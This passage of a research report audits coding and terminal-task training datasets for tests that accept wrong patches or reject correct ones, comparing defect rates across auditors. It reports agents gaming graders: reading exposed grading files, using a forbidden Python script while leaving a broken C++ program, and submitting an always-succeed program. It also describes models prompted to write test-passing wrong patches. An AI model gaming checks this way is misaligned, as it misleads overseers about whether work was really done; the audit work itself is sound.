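*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale-SWE as a multi-agent system that automates everything from choosing projects to generating the test harness. In the paper's own dataset, OpenSWE, an agent also writes each grading script and adds tests where the original pull request left gaps. The pipeline keeps a task if the script fails before the reference fix and passes after it, and if another agent finds no shortcut in the script. The tests may still not match the issue after checks of this kind. In one of the paper's examples, the issue requires checking a full commit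 identifier, but its first seven characters are enough to pass the test.

### Reference fixes and empty attempts, run again

A task that worked for its developer may fail elsewhere because containers break, tests depend on outside servers, and expected outputs change over time. Prime Intellect repeated the reference check and the empty-attempt check on several released datasets and published the results and the excluded tasks in July 2026.

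| Dataset | Tasks before | Tasks after | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1.2% |
| SWE-Lego, real-data part | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2.5% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 14.8% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 52.5% |

Prime Intellect ran the datasets in full, so sampling error isn't a concern, but the rules for keeping a task differed. R2E-Gym and SWE-Lego tasks had the ten retries mentioned earlier, while a Multi-SWE task had to pass two runs of the reference fix as well as the empty-attempt check. A task whose tests fail at random in 30% of runs would almost always be kept if it needed one success in ten tries, but only 49% of the time if it had to pass two runs out of two. Some of the gap between 1.2% and 52.5% could come from this difference, and some from Multi-SWE's seven programming languages, each with its own build tools.

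These checks also don't examine the issue text. In R2E-Gym the issue is the model-written part, so the 1.2% measures almost none of the model's work. Most of the 56 dropped tasks had timing-sensitive or network-sensitive tests from two networking libraries, aiohttp and tornado. The 14.8% for Scale-SWE is more informative about model-written material, since agents built the containers and the harness that failed. Prime Intellect reports no re-run of SWE-smith.

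SWE-rebench V2 shrank much more, from 32,079 tasks to 6,275. Prime Intellect removed tasks whose results varied between two runs of the reference fix. It also removed every task in languages where the containers were broken on a large scale, which would have removed sound tasks too, so the 80% drop isn't a defect rate.

Faults in SWE-rebench V2 might come in groups partly because of how the dataset was built. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, had an agent work out the installation once for each project, using the project's most recent task, and reused the result for all its other tasks. A model also wrote the programs that turn each project's test output into passes and failures. One mistake in either can damage every task from a project. Before release, the team ran each task with and without the reference fix and kept it only if at least one test went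 from failing to passing, so the tasks did work on their machines.

Badertdinov and colleagues also tried to remove under-specified issues. They kept a task only if three models all found its issue clear enough, which reduced 41,349 tasks to 32,079. This filter probably missed many under-specified issues. On 1,699 issues that people had labelled, one model using the chosen prompt identified only about 10% of the under-specified ones, although 83% of the issues it flagged were under-specified. Three models together should catch somewhat more. When the team ran seven models on 300 of the tasks, they still found tests that expected names the issue didn't mention, and issues that relied on web pages an agent might not be able to open.

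The re-runs don't count another fault, which is that agents can read the grading files in some containers. The original R2E-Gym containers exposed the tests, and the Multi-SWE containers exposed the grading scripts. Their developers designed them for systems that attach the tests at the end, where readable grading files cause no trouble. In reinforcement learning the agent works in the same container, so Prime Intellect hides these files until grading. It has seen agents in its own training runs exploit access to grading material, and it plans to move grading into a separate sandbox.

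### Plausible wrong patches in place of an empty one

*Arctic-SWE* describes a check that uses wrong patches harder to reject than an empty attempt, on tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. Of 21,099 tasks, 3,238 (15.3%) failed an initial check, which ran the tests on the reference fix and the original code. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B then examined the other 17,861. Given the reference fix, the tests and a command line, it wrote wrong patches that a solver might produce from the issue and scored them with the program that assigns reward in training.

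| Finding | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reference fix doesn't solve the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| The tests accept a plausible wrong patch | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| The tests are too strict or check something else | 4,028 | 22.6% |
| The issue leaves out something that the tests require | 1,233 | 6.9% |
| No fault found | 6,267 | 35.1% |
| Failed rewrite or error by the judge | 56 | 0.3% |

The agent checked each task for faults in a fixed order and stopped at the first serious one. It looked for missing requirements only in the roughly 7,500 tasks that had passed the earlier checks, and found them in 16%. The 6.9% figure therefore understates how common under-specified issues are.

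The 30% figure depends on test runs, which showed that the tests accept a patch, and on a model, which labeled the patch wrong. The repairs partly support those labels. For 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks, the developers could add tests that reject the patches labeled wrong and still accept the reference fix. A patch that fails the new tests behaves differently from the reference, but it may still be a valid alternative.

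Rajan shows why an auditor has to compare each supposedly wrong patch with the reference fix. He asked models to write patches that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 91 passing patches without seeing any of the reference fix, and 28 of them (31%) matched it apart from trivial differences such as spacing. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the right one. An auditor who counted every passing patch as an exploit would have reported sound tests as defective. Rajan made this mistake in his first version, which gave a rate of 28.6% for the 49 tasks. Three of the 14 tasks counted in that rate passed only with the reference fix, and removing them gave the 22.4% mentioned at the start of this report.

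Even the corrected rate depends heavily on which model writes the patches, although the tests were the same every time. The 22.4% came from Claude Sonnet 4. With the same prompt, which includes part of the reference fix, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found a passing patch that behaved differently on 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. Without the excerpt, the rate was 32.0%.

Rajan tried the same attack on 20 R2E-Gym tasks and got a usable result for 16. A wrong patch passed the tests in two to four of those. The count is uncertain because the run saved only excerpts of the patches, and for two tasks every passing patch was described as doing what the reference fix does. With so few tasks, the Wilson intervals for the low and high counts together span 3% to 50%, so we can learn very little about R2E-Gym's tests from this sample.

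To test graders that inspect output files, Rajan damaged the correct output by scaling numbers, shuffling rows or removing part of a file, then ran the grader on the result. Across 40 tasks in a science benchmark, 35 graders rejected every clearly wrong output and five accepted at least one. The models he had used to attack the graders hadn't broken any of those five, because they had looked for shortcuts to a reward and not for tolerances that were too wide.

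### Rewarded patches beside the reference fix

An attack shows what the tests would permit, so Rajan also examined patches that models had already submitted, to find out how often tests had rewarded wrong work in practice. SWE-smith's developers had released 5,016 trajectories that they used to fine-tune a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They kept each trajectory because its patch passed the tests. The model was trained by imitation, but the tests decided which attempts counted as successes, as they would in reinforcement learning.

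The audit, in its version of November 2026, had five steps.

1. Rajan extracted 3,973 patches and compared their text with the reference fixes. 280 matched and 3,693 differed.
2. He took one differing patch per task from 12 of the 123 projects.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 read the issue, the reference fix and the patch, and wrote a script that calls the changed code on a handful of inputs. It marked which inputs the issue describes.
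4. The script ran twice with the reference fix and once with the patch. If an input gave two different results with the reference fix, Rajan dropped it, since its result varied by chance.
5. If the patch and the reference fix disagreed on an input that the issue describes, Opus 5.5 judged whether the patch was wrong, harmless or unclear.

For `parse_price`, the script might test "1,200,000". The reference fix returns 1200000, and the patch that removes only one comma returns 1200, so the patch is wrong. Another patch might return 1200.0 where the reference returns 1200. That also counts as a difference, but a reviewer would probably call it harmless.

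Rajan applied the same procedure to trajectories from R2E-Gym, using five projects.

| Result | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with a usable result | 873 | 485 |
| Differ from the reference fix on some input | 530 (60.7%) | About 76% |
| Differ on a case that the issue describes | 169 (19.4%) | 81 (16.7%) |
| Judged wrong by Opus 5.5 | 60 (6.9%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| Also judged wrong by a second model | 56 (6.4%) | 25 (5.2%) |

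The 60.7% rate is nearly nine times the 6.9% rate, though both describe the same 873 patches. Most differences are not errors. In SWE-smith, the review classed 91 of the 169 differences on described cases as harmless, for example because items came out in another order, and 18 as unclear. R2E-Gym patches differed from the reference more often, probably because its fixes are real changes that programmers could have written in many ways, while a SWE-smith fix only reverses a small planted bug.

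The wrong patches point to several weaknesses in the tests. Some patches handled only the exact case in the test, which shows that the tests checked a single example of a general requirement. One patch loaded 400 of the 589 components that a registry should contain, and its tests evidently didn't check the full list. Another removed the requirement for a secure connection from part of a login system. In R2E-Gym, a patch made a cookie available to every subdomain of a site, which the setting at issue was supposed to prevent. Tests seldom check what a program must not do, so faults like the last two are easy to miss.

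The 6.9% depends on the judgment of models, as no person labelled any of the cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the 169 cases without seeing the earlier verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 patches first judged wrong, but judged another 32 wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both reviewers must judge a patch wrong and 10.5% if one is enough. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.58). A fresh copy of Opus 5.5 agreed with the original review on 90% of a random 40 cases, but two copies of the same model may share the same misjudgments.

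Another part of Rajan's paper gives a reason for caution about model reviewers. A judge predicted whether newly written tests would reject particular wrong patches. Of the 61 positive verdicts that running the tests could settle, 30 were wrong. The SWE-smith reviewers had an easier job because they saw the probe results, and they could only dismiss differences that execution had already found.

The 873 patches exclude those identical to the reference fix. If such patches were as common in the 12 projects as in the whole collection, including them would lower the SWE-smith rate from 6.9% to about 6.4%. The same adjustment would lower R2E-Gym's rate from 5.4% to about 4.6%. Rajan didn't review the 361 SWE-smith patches that differed only on cases outside the issue. Some of those may have broken other parts of the project, and counting them would raise the rate. The 12 projects were not a random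 sample, so the published interval of 5.4% to 8.7% covers only chance variation.

In 15 SWE-smith cases classed as harmless in the review, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. The model-written issue and the planted bug described slightly different changes. This is the only result in the audit that directly concerns the model-written part of SWE-smith. Fifteen out of 873 is 1.7%, but the true share of mismatched tasks could be much higher, because the data included only patches that passed the tests. If the tests had required the reference fix's behaviour, a patch that followed the issue would have failed and been excluded.

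Rajan later searched the remaining SWE-smith trajectories and raised the count of wrong patches to 324. For 290 of them, he has a new test that the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails, which is much stronger evidence of a behavioural difference than a reviewer's opinion. Dividing 324 by 5,016 would not give a reliable defect rate, because the second search used different models and stricter screening, and included patches reconstructed from attempts that had ended before submission.

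The same approach found fewer wrong patches in Open-SWE-Traces, NVIDIA's collection of attempts at SWE-rebench V2 tasks. Of 384 rewarded patches, one per task, Rajan's reviewers judged nine wrong (2.3%, Wilson interval 1.2% to 4.4%). Seven were incomplete fixes or broke something. The other two came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch could receive full reward without addressing the issue.

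The 2.3% rate for SWE-rebench V2, where people wrote the issues and fixes, isn't directly comparable with the 6.9% rate for synthetic tasks. Rajan required more agreement among reviewers for SWE-rebench V2, and the attempts came from different models working on different projects. He didn't further review another eight patches that only one of two screening models flagged as wrong. Counting them would raise the SWE-rebench V2 rate to 4.4%.

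### Correct patches that SWE-Gym's tests reject

Rajan started from patches that had passed, so he couldn't find correct patches that the tests had rejected. Zhang and colleagues looked for such patches in their SWE-Gym audit, which also gives a human-sourced baseline for the synthetic collections.

Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read every check in the tests that the reference fix must turn from failing to passing. The models flagged a check if it might reject a correct patch. Each model's coding agent then wrote a witness patch, which follows the issue but differs from the reference fix in the flagged detail, and ran the tests on it. In the `parse_price` task, the patch with the message "no price given" would be a witness patch.

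A task counted as faulty if the tests rejected the witness and the model that wrote the witness considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. The two models also reviewed each other's witnesses and debated the case on 374 tasks, mostly ones where they disagreed or were unsure. This cleared 171 tasks.

This procedure identified 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks as faulty, the 55% mentioned earlier. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts (48% of all tasks), and only one model upheld the other 128. On 810 tasks, witnesses from both models failed the same test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark drawn from real projects, are broken.

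About half of SWE-Gym's faulty tasks had tests for behaviour not requested in the issue. One issue was a request to split a function's long results into pages, but a test also required this for a second function not mentioned in the issue. Other tests depended on unstated function names, exact strings or arbitrary design choices. An issue for the data library pandas was a request for a warning about an outdated way of passing in data, but the test passed only if the warning used the exact sentence that the project's own programmer had written.

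These faults are much more common among tasks that a model never solves. Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 tasks and measured difficulty by having the small model Qwen3.5-9B attempt each one eight times. A test rejected correct fixes in 57 of the 77 tasks that the model never solved (74%) and in 85 of the 435 that it sometimes solved (20%). These counts exclude tasks that Zhang and colleagues could later repair by adding to the issue. The contrast remains under other definitions.

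| Tasks counted as faulty | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Main definition | 74% | 20% |
| Also counting tasks that could be repaired | 83% | 28% |
| Only verdicts that both models upheld | 68% | 13% |
| Human labels from a separate project, on a larger pool of tasks | 61% | 21% |

The contrast also shows how much a dataset's overall defect rate depends on its mix of easy and hard tasks. In the 512-task sample, 142 tasks (28%) were faulty under the main definition, about half the rate for the full audit. This is partly because never-solved tasks made up 15% of the sample, compared with 54% of the pool it came from.

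Removing every never-solved task would eliminate 57 of the 142 faulty tasks and leave 85. Failure is stronger evidence of a fault after more attempts. When Qwen got 16 more attempts and a larger budget on the never-solved tasks in the pool, 79% of the tasks it still failed to solve were faulty, compared with 34% of those it solved.

Two authors checked a sample by hand without seeing the models' verdicts. For 45 flagged checks, they judged whether the issue or the existing code settled what the test required, and in 33 cases both said that neither did. They agreed with the models on all eight checks from never-solved tasks, but on only 25 of 37 (68%) from tasks that Qwen sometimes solved. The 20% rate under the main definition is therefore probably too high. Multiplying it by 68% gives about 13%, which happens to match the rate for verdicts that both models upheld. The audit seems to have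 missed few faults. Zhang and colleagues ran the full procedure of witnesses and debate on 79 tasks that the models had cleared, and found only two faulty.

### Wrong patches that SWE-Gym's tests accept

Zhang and colleagues also looked for false positives, on tasks that had already passed the audit for over-strict tests. They collected 1,854 distinct Qwen patches that passed the tests. A patch counted as a false positive only if both models classified it as incorrect and a script confirmed it. The script had to give the same output with the original code and the reference fix, but a different output with the patch, so it catches regressions, where a patch breaks something that used to work. One patch passed every test but made a pandas function ignore one of its options.

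This rule identified 484 false positives, the 26.1% mentioned earlier. Another 37.3% of the patches were undetermined because the models gave different verdicts, gave uncertain ones, or both flagged the patch as wrong without a script to confirm it. Both models accepted the remaining 36.6%. When two authors checked cases by hand, one agreed that the patch was wrong in 10 of 15 and the other in 12 of 15, so some of the 484 may be acceptable. The undetermined group probably contains more wrong patches, including incomplete fixes, which the rule can't detect.

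### Why the two audits' rates don't compare

The 26.1% and 6.9% figures don't show that SWE-Gym's human-written tests let through four times as many wrong patches as SWE-smith's. The 55% is even less comparable to Rajan's figures, because it measures tasks that reject correct work.

| | SWE-smith, by Rajan | SWE-Gym, by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | One per task, excluding copies of the reference fix | All distinct passing patches from eight attempts per task |
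| Tasks | From 12 projects, not chosen at random | Already checked for over-strict tests |
| What makes a patch wrong | It fails on a case that the issue describes | It breaks behaviour that the reference fix leaves alone |
| Share judged wrong | 6.9% | 26.1% |

The definitions of a wrong patch hardly overlap. Rajan would count the patch that removes only the first comma, and so reads "1,200,000" as 1200, because the issue is about prices with commas. Zhang and colleagues wouldn't, because their rule requires the original code and the reference fix to agree on the input, and here the original code returned 1 while the reference fix returns 1200000. They would count a patch that handles commas correctly but makes `parse_price("-5")` return 5, because the original code and the reference fix both return −5. Rajan's reviewers would never see that error, because the issue doesn't mention negative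 prices.

Any regressions of this second kind would be among the 361 SWE-smith patches that differed only outside the issue. The share of wrong patches is 6.9% if none of them is a regression and 48% if all of them are. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is wide enough that SWE-smith's tests could be better or worse than SWE-Gym's.

The two datasets may have different faults. Developers usually write a pull request's tests with the finished fix at hand, so the tests can easily include details that no reader of the issue would know. SWE-smith's tests check how the project behaved before anyone planted a bug, so a patch that restores this behaviour should pass. False negatives might therefore be rarer in SWE-smith, except where the model-written issue describes the bug badly. A witness audit of SWE-smith could test this, but it would cost more than Rajan's probes, which came to about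 $46 for the SWE-smith patches, or five cents each. Zhang and colleagues spent at least $1.30 per task, so auditing 1,000 SWE-smith tasks the same way would cost at least $1,300.

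## Four checks of one terminal-task dataset

In a repository task, an auditor can compare each attempt with a reference fix. The terminal tasks in TMAX, which are entirely model-written, don't seem to include one, because Ivison and colleagues list no reference solution among a task's parts. Four teams, including the developers, have since checked all or nearly all of the roughly 14,600 tasks. The shares that passed were 100%, 36%, 34% and 8%.

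### From random attributes to a finished task

The TMAX pipeline first draws values for nine attributes, such as the field, the skills, the programming language, the number of commands and the kind of user who might ask for the work. Gemini 3 Pro then writes a task that fits those values. For example, the values might specify a security task in Bash that takes 30 to 60 commands, written for someone investigating an alert at 3am. Some tasks include an image, a recording, a video or a compiled program without its source code.

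Another attribute determines how the test script grades the result. The script may require an exact text or a minimum score, such as a program speed at least 1.3 times the original. It may require a filter to block every malicious file in one collection and keep every harmless file in another. It may also send requests to a service the agent has set up, or compare the agent's program with a reference program on random inputs.

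Ivison and colleagues skipped the expensive step of having a strong model attempt each task before release, because their training method already ignores any task on which all attempts get the same reward. Like a pass-rate filter, this does not exclude a task with a loose test that some wrong attempts pass and others fail.

They describe no reference check or empty-attempt check either. They now report a review by a model judge. That review must have come after the first release, because they based it on a rubric that Yao and colleagues had already applied to the TMAX tasks.

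### Four checks, four pass rates

In July 2026, Prime Intellect started the container and ran the setup for each of 14,600 TMAX tasks, and all of them worked. The company had also run reference fixes and empty attempts on several repository datasets, but it reports only the startup results for TMAX.

To select good tasks for training, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the instruction, test script and container recipe for each of 14,399 tasks, without running anything. GPT-5.4 labeled each task either as clean or with one of seven faults. It judged 35.8% of the tasks clean and 40.4% to have a verifier that was too weak. It assigned the remaining 23.8% one of the other six faults, such as a leaked answer or an instruction that contradicts the tests.

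Ivison and colleagues later had a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, apply the same eight labels to all 14,601 original tasks. It labelled 7.7% of them as clean, 76.4% as having a verifier that was too weak, 10.9% as leaking the answer and 3.0% as having a conflict between the instruction and the verifier.

The fourth check comes from *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026), a paper mainly about training on attempts from computers that the trainer doesn't control. They converted TMAX to run without internet access and kept a task only if its verifier accepted the reference solution, rejected an empty attempt and rejected altered versions of the right answer. They kept 4,998 of the 14,601 tasks.

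| Auditor | Method | Criterion | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | Start every container | Setup finishes without error | Task (14,600) | 100% passed |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.4 reads the files | An attempt that follows the instruction can pass, and the tests check whether the work is right | Task (14,399) | 35.8% clean |
| Ivison and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol labels each task | No fault, including any failure to test the final state fully | Task (14,601) | 7.7% clean |
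| Fanucci and El Hassani | Run each task offline | Reference accepted; empty attempt and altered answers rejected | Task (14,601) | 34.2% kept |

The unit is the same in every row, so the differences must come from the methods, the criteria and the auditors' equipment.

### How much a verifier has to test

The two model judges differed mostly on weak verifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave that label almost twice as often as GPT-5.4. The other faults combined were less common in GPT-5.6 Sol's results (15.9% of tasks) than in GPT-5.4's (23.8%).

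Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Ivison and colleagues call a verifier too weak if it doesn't fully test the final state. Test scripts rarely check everything an instruction asks for, so a judge that takes "fully" literally will flag most tasks. Yao and colleagues count a defect only if the verifier can pass when the agent hasn't solved the task, for example because it checks only the format of the output.

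Their definition still leaves a lot to the judge's interpretation. One task that GPT-5.4 flagged asked for a C program that scans old log files and then watches a folder for new ones. The instruction named the system functions to use. The tests checked that a program called `archiver` was running and that its counts were right before and after a new file arrived. A Python program could pass, although it would do the job the user presumably cared about. Another flagged task required a script that generates a report from several configuration files. The tests never ran the script and only looked for the expected lines in the report, so an agent could have passed by typing the report by hand.

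Models exploit gaps like these. In a third TMAX task, the instruction asked for a C++ program that finds the fastest route between two data centres, and it forbade a separate Python solution. The agent's C++ program kept timing out, so the agent used a Python script to write the answer and left the broken program in place. The agent still received full reward, because the tests passed with an executable C++ program and a correct answer.

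The 76.4% is the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol flagged as allowing false positives. An untested requirement produces a false positive only when a model violates it, so the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong could be much lower.

A check of GPT-5.4's verdicts suggests that fewer than 35.8% of the tasks are clean. Yao and colleagues took 15 tasks from each of the eight verdict categories and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge these 120 tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's labels.

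| GPT-5.4's verdict | Opus 4.8: clean | Opus 4.8: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (15 tasks) | 6 | 9 |
| Faulty (105 tasks) | 11 | 94 |

The models agreed on whether a task was faulty in 100 of 120 cases (83%). However, 105 of the tasks came from faulty categories, so chance alone would produce much of this agreement, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.28.

Opus 4.8 confirmed 90% of the "faulty" verdicts but only 40% of the "clean" ones. If it confirmed "clean" verdicts at the same rate across the whole dataset, both models would accept about 14% of the tasks. That estimate is based on only 15 tasks, and the Wilson interval for the 40% gives a range of 7% to 23%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.7% is just inside this range, so it may be less of an outlier than it looks.

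### One label for several faults

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 chose the same label, out of eight, for only 27 of the 120 tasks (22.5%). A task can have several faults, but each judge had to choose one. If a test script compares the output with a stored answer and the agent can read that answer, one judge might report a leak and another a weak verifier.

Giving each task a single label distorts the shares for particular faults, but not the clean share, because a task with any fault isn't clean. A judge that usually chooses "verifier too weak" for tasks with several faults will report fewer leaks, even if it detects them all. The true share of tasks with a leaked answer could therefore be well above the 10.9% that Ivison and colleagues report. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each fault would avoid this problem.

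### Reading the files or running the task

In the invented task described earlier, an agent counts a web server's errors for each day in March. Small changes to this task show which faults each kind of check can detect.

| Change to the log-counting task | Starting the container | Reading the files | Running reference, empty and altered attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts any 31 whole numbers | Misses it | Can detect it | Detects it |
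| The instruction requires Bash, but the grader checks only the numbers | Misses it | Depends on strictness | Misses it |
| `expected.json` lies beside the logs | Misses it | Can detect it | Misses it |
| The grader stores a wrong count for one day | Misses it | Only by recounting | Detects it, if the reference is right |

Some real faults in TMAX are hard to see without solving the task. One task asked for a probability from a stated formula, $(1 - e^{-x})\,p$, rounded to six decimal places. For $x = 2.99$ and $p = 0.7$ the answer is 0.664799, but the test script checked for 0.664815, so the agent calculated the right number and got no reward. A judge would have had to repeat the calculation to notice the error, but running a correct reference solution against the test would have revealed it immediately.

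Other faults appear only when the agent interacts with the environment. In one task, the agent had to write a replacement for a program that compares version numbers. The supplied program reported success on every input the agent tried, including a check of whether version 0.9.0 was at least 1.0.0. So the agent submitted a program that always reports success, and it passed because the tests compared it with the broken original. A reference check might also have missed this, since a reference solution that imitates the broken program would pass.

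Some tasks have tests that are incompatible with the environment. Yao and colleagues describe a task with a supplied web server that accepts files only through a particular kind of upload form. One test sent the file without the form and passed only if the server accepted it. An agent that followed the instruction passed three of the four tests and got no reward.

The reading and running checks gave very different results. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 1,125 tasks clean, but Fanucci and El Hassani kept 4,998, so at least 3,873 of the tasks they kept (77%) had some fault according to GPT-5.6 Sol.

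Only 3,441 of the 14,601 tasks, including the clean ones, had a label other than the one for a weak verifier. At least 1,557 of the 4,998 kept tasks therefore had a verifier that GPT-5.6 Sol considered too weak but that rejected the altered answers. The real number is probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that the kept tasks include all 3,441 with other labels.

This doesn't prove that the judge was wrong. The altered answers may have been easy to reject, and a verifier that rejects wrong numbers can still fail to check for the method that the instruction requires. The conversion may also have changed some of the test scripts.

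GPT-5.4 classified 35.8% of the tasks as clean, and Fanucci and El Hassani kept 34.2%. The two checks could have produced these similar totals by choosing entirely different tasks. If their choices were unrelated, only about 12% of the tasks would pass both.

After GPT-5.4 had read the task files, Yao and colleagues had it attempt each clean task twice and dropped any task it failed both times. About 3,500 of the roughly 5,150 clean tasks (35.8% of 14,399) remained, so about a third failed this execution check. Yao and colleagues attribute these failures to excessive difficulty or incompatibility with their training setup, but some of the tasks could also have faults that GPT-5.4 missed when it read the files.

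### Losses from the auditor's own setup

A task may fail in one auditor's sandbox and run normally in another. When Ivison and colleagues trained models on other terminal datasets for comparison, they had to remove 510 of the 5,648 tasks in TerminalTraj (9%). In 509 of them, a small system utility lacked an option that their software used to run commands. An auditor with the same software could have reported this incompatibility as a 9% defect rate. Their sandbox also couldn't reliably run four of the 100 tasks in Terminal-Bench Lite, an evaluation set, because of how it handles file permissions and user accounts.

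Fanucci and El Hassani's conversion could have caused more of these losses. For example, a task that downloads a package might work as released but fail offline. They report only the final count, so it's unclear how many of the 9,603 lost tasks were removed because the conversion failed, the reference solution failed, an empty attempt passed, or a wrong answer was accepted.

The reference solutions are another possible source of losses. The original tasks apparently had none, and *Gumbel Substitution* doesn't explain how the solutions were produced. If a model wrote them, the check would have removed sound tasks that were too hard for that model.

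The tasks that survived seem to be much easier to pass. Fanucci and El Hassani tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 200 of them, and it passed 82.2% of the time. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model on their repaired version of TMAX, it failed every attempt at roughly 40% of the tasks it encountered. Differences in software and time limits probably can't account for such a large gap. The checks must have removed many tasks that the model never passes, though these could have been broken, hard or both.

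The 34.2% therefore does not estimate the share of sound tasks. It excludes sound tasks that failed for reasons on the auditors' side, and it includes tasks with leaked answers, because none of the three tests would detect a leak.

### Repairs without a second classification

Ivison and colleagues tried to repair most of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had flagged. They attempted repairs for the three most common faults and dropped the tasks with other faults. For each repair, they gave the same model the task and its label and asked for a fixed version. Fixing a weak verifier meant making the tests stricter, while fixing a leaked answer could mean removing it from the container.

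| Label | Tasks | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier too weak | 11,160 | 10,990 | 170 |
| Answer leaked | 1,592 | 1,018 | 574 |
| Instruction and verifier conflict | 441 | 432 | 9 |
| Instruction and environment conflict | 177 | 0 | 177 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Other fault | 83 | 0 | 83 |
| Clean | 1,125 | Not needed | 0 |
| **Total** | **14,601** | **12,440** | **1,036** |

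The final dataset, TMAX-13K, has 13,565 tasks, 92% of which were repaired. After the repairs, the team spot-checked that the containers could be built and had the required software. They didn't classify the repaired tasks again, so the remaining defect rate is unknown. If one repair in ten had failed, for instance, about 9% of the final dataset would still be faulty.

GPT-5.6 Sol both diagnosed and repaired the tasks, so a fault it missed the first time could easily remain. Each task also had only one label, which adds to this risk. If a task had both a weak verifier and a leaked answer, the repair request included only one of them, although the model may have found the other while working on the files.

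Stricter tests can also reject correct work. In one of the original TMAX tasks, the agent had to fix a text-processing program written in Rust, and its program produced exactly the right output. But it got no reward, because one test searched the program for the text `is_alphabetic` and the agent had used `is_ascii_alphabetic`, which does what the instruction asked. A model asked to strengthen a verifier may add tests like this one, because searching the code is an easy way to enforce a required method.

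When the *Arctic-SWE* team added tests to repository tasks, they could confirm that the reference fix still passed. Ivison and colleagues describe no similar check of their repairs. They had Gemini 3 Flash attempt a sample of 250 tasks from TMAX-13K eight times each, and it failed every attempt on 40% of them. The share of tasks it passed at least once rose only from 57% after four attempts to 60% after eight. The team acknowledges that some of the unsolved tasks may be infeasible and left them in the dataset. Training on the repaired tasks gave better models than training on the originals, but this average improvement doesn't show how many faulty tasks remain.

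### What would decide between the rates

People could settle much of the disagreement by labelling a shared sample, but none of the four teams reports human labels for a sample of TMAX tasks. The closest is Opus 4.8's review of 120 tasks, which compares one model with another.

A human review of 100 random tasks would be enough to tell which judge was closer. If the reviewers found 36 clean tasks, the Wilson interval would be 27% to 46%, and if they found 8, it would be 4% to 15%. They would first have to agree on how much a verifier has to test, or they would reproduce the same disagreement about strictness.

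Reviewers would learn more from four separate questions than from a single label. They could ask whether a correct attempt can fail, whether a wrong attempt can pass, whether the agent can read the answer, and whether the container has everything the task needs. They could answer the first two by writing an attempt and running it, as the SWE-Gym auditors did with their witness patches.

Human review would be most useful for tasks on which the checks conflict, including at least 1,557 that GPT-5.6 Sol rated as weakly tested but whose tests rejected every altered answer. If reviewers could write wrong attempts that pass the tests for most of these tasks, the altered answers were too easy to reject. If they rarely could, GPT-5.6 Sol was too strict, and many of the 10,990 verifier repairs were probably unnecessary.

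### Measurements of other terminal datasets

Yao and colleagues also applied their rubric to TermiGen and TerminalTraj, two other collections of terminal tasks. GPT-5.4 judged only 10.1% of TermiGen's tasks and 3.3% of TerminalTraj's to be clean. Weak verifiers were again the most common fault, at 51.4% and 67.2%. Another 19.6% of TermiGen's tasks had a mismatch. TermiGen's developers used its environments to collect examples for fine-tuning.

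For some other datasets, researchers have measured only whether the tasks run or how often a model passes them. Ivison and colleagues measured both when they compared datasets.

| Dataset | Tasks that their sandbox couldn't run | Sampled tasks that Gemini 3 Flash never passed in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 0 of 2,492 | 5% |
| CLI-Gym | 28 of 1,552 | 45% |
| TermiGen | 0 of 3,556 | 34% |
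| TerminalTraj | 510 of 5,648 | 35% |
| SETA | 0 of 4,567 | Not reported |
| Terminal-Lego | 0 of 15,048 | Not reported |

Neither column is a defect rate. The 5% for Endless Terminals suggests that few of its tasks are unsolvable, but Gemini 3 Flash passed 92% of its first attempts on them, which could mean that the tasks are easy, that the tests are lenient, or both. The 45% for CLI-Gym could reflect faulty tasks or hard ones, because its tasks also take more steps than those of most other sets. T1's developers had a judge look for faults, but the 39% rejection rate applies to drafts and depends on a different rubric.

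Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, ran 734 tasks from six datasets, including TMAX and SETA, to measure how often an agent has to read one command's output before it can choose the next command. They told the agent its turn limit and looked for the smallest limit at which it could still pass. Of the synthetic tasks their main test model could solve, 94% needed no more than three turns. Such tasks may offer little practice in long work, but their verifiers can still be sound.

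Terminal-Lego would be one of the easier datasets to audit further. Prime Intellect says the dataset's tasks come from real StackOverflow questions and that each has a hidden test script and a reference solution. An auditor could run each test script against the reference solution and an empty attempt without writing any solutions.

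## Training experiments with known amounts of faulty data

A dataset's defect rate doesn't show how much its defects will harm a model trained on it, so researchers train the same model on cleaner and faultier versions of the dataset and compare the results on problems held out of the training data.

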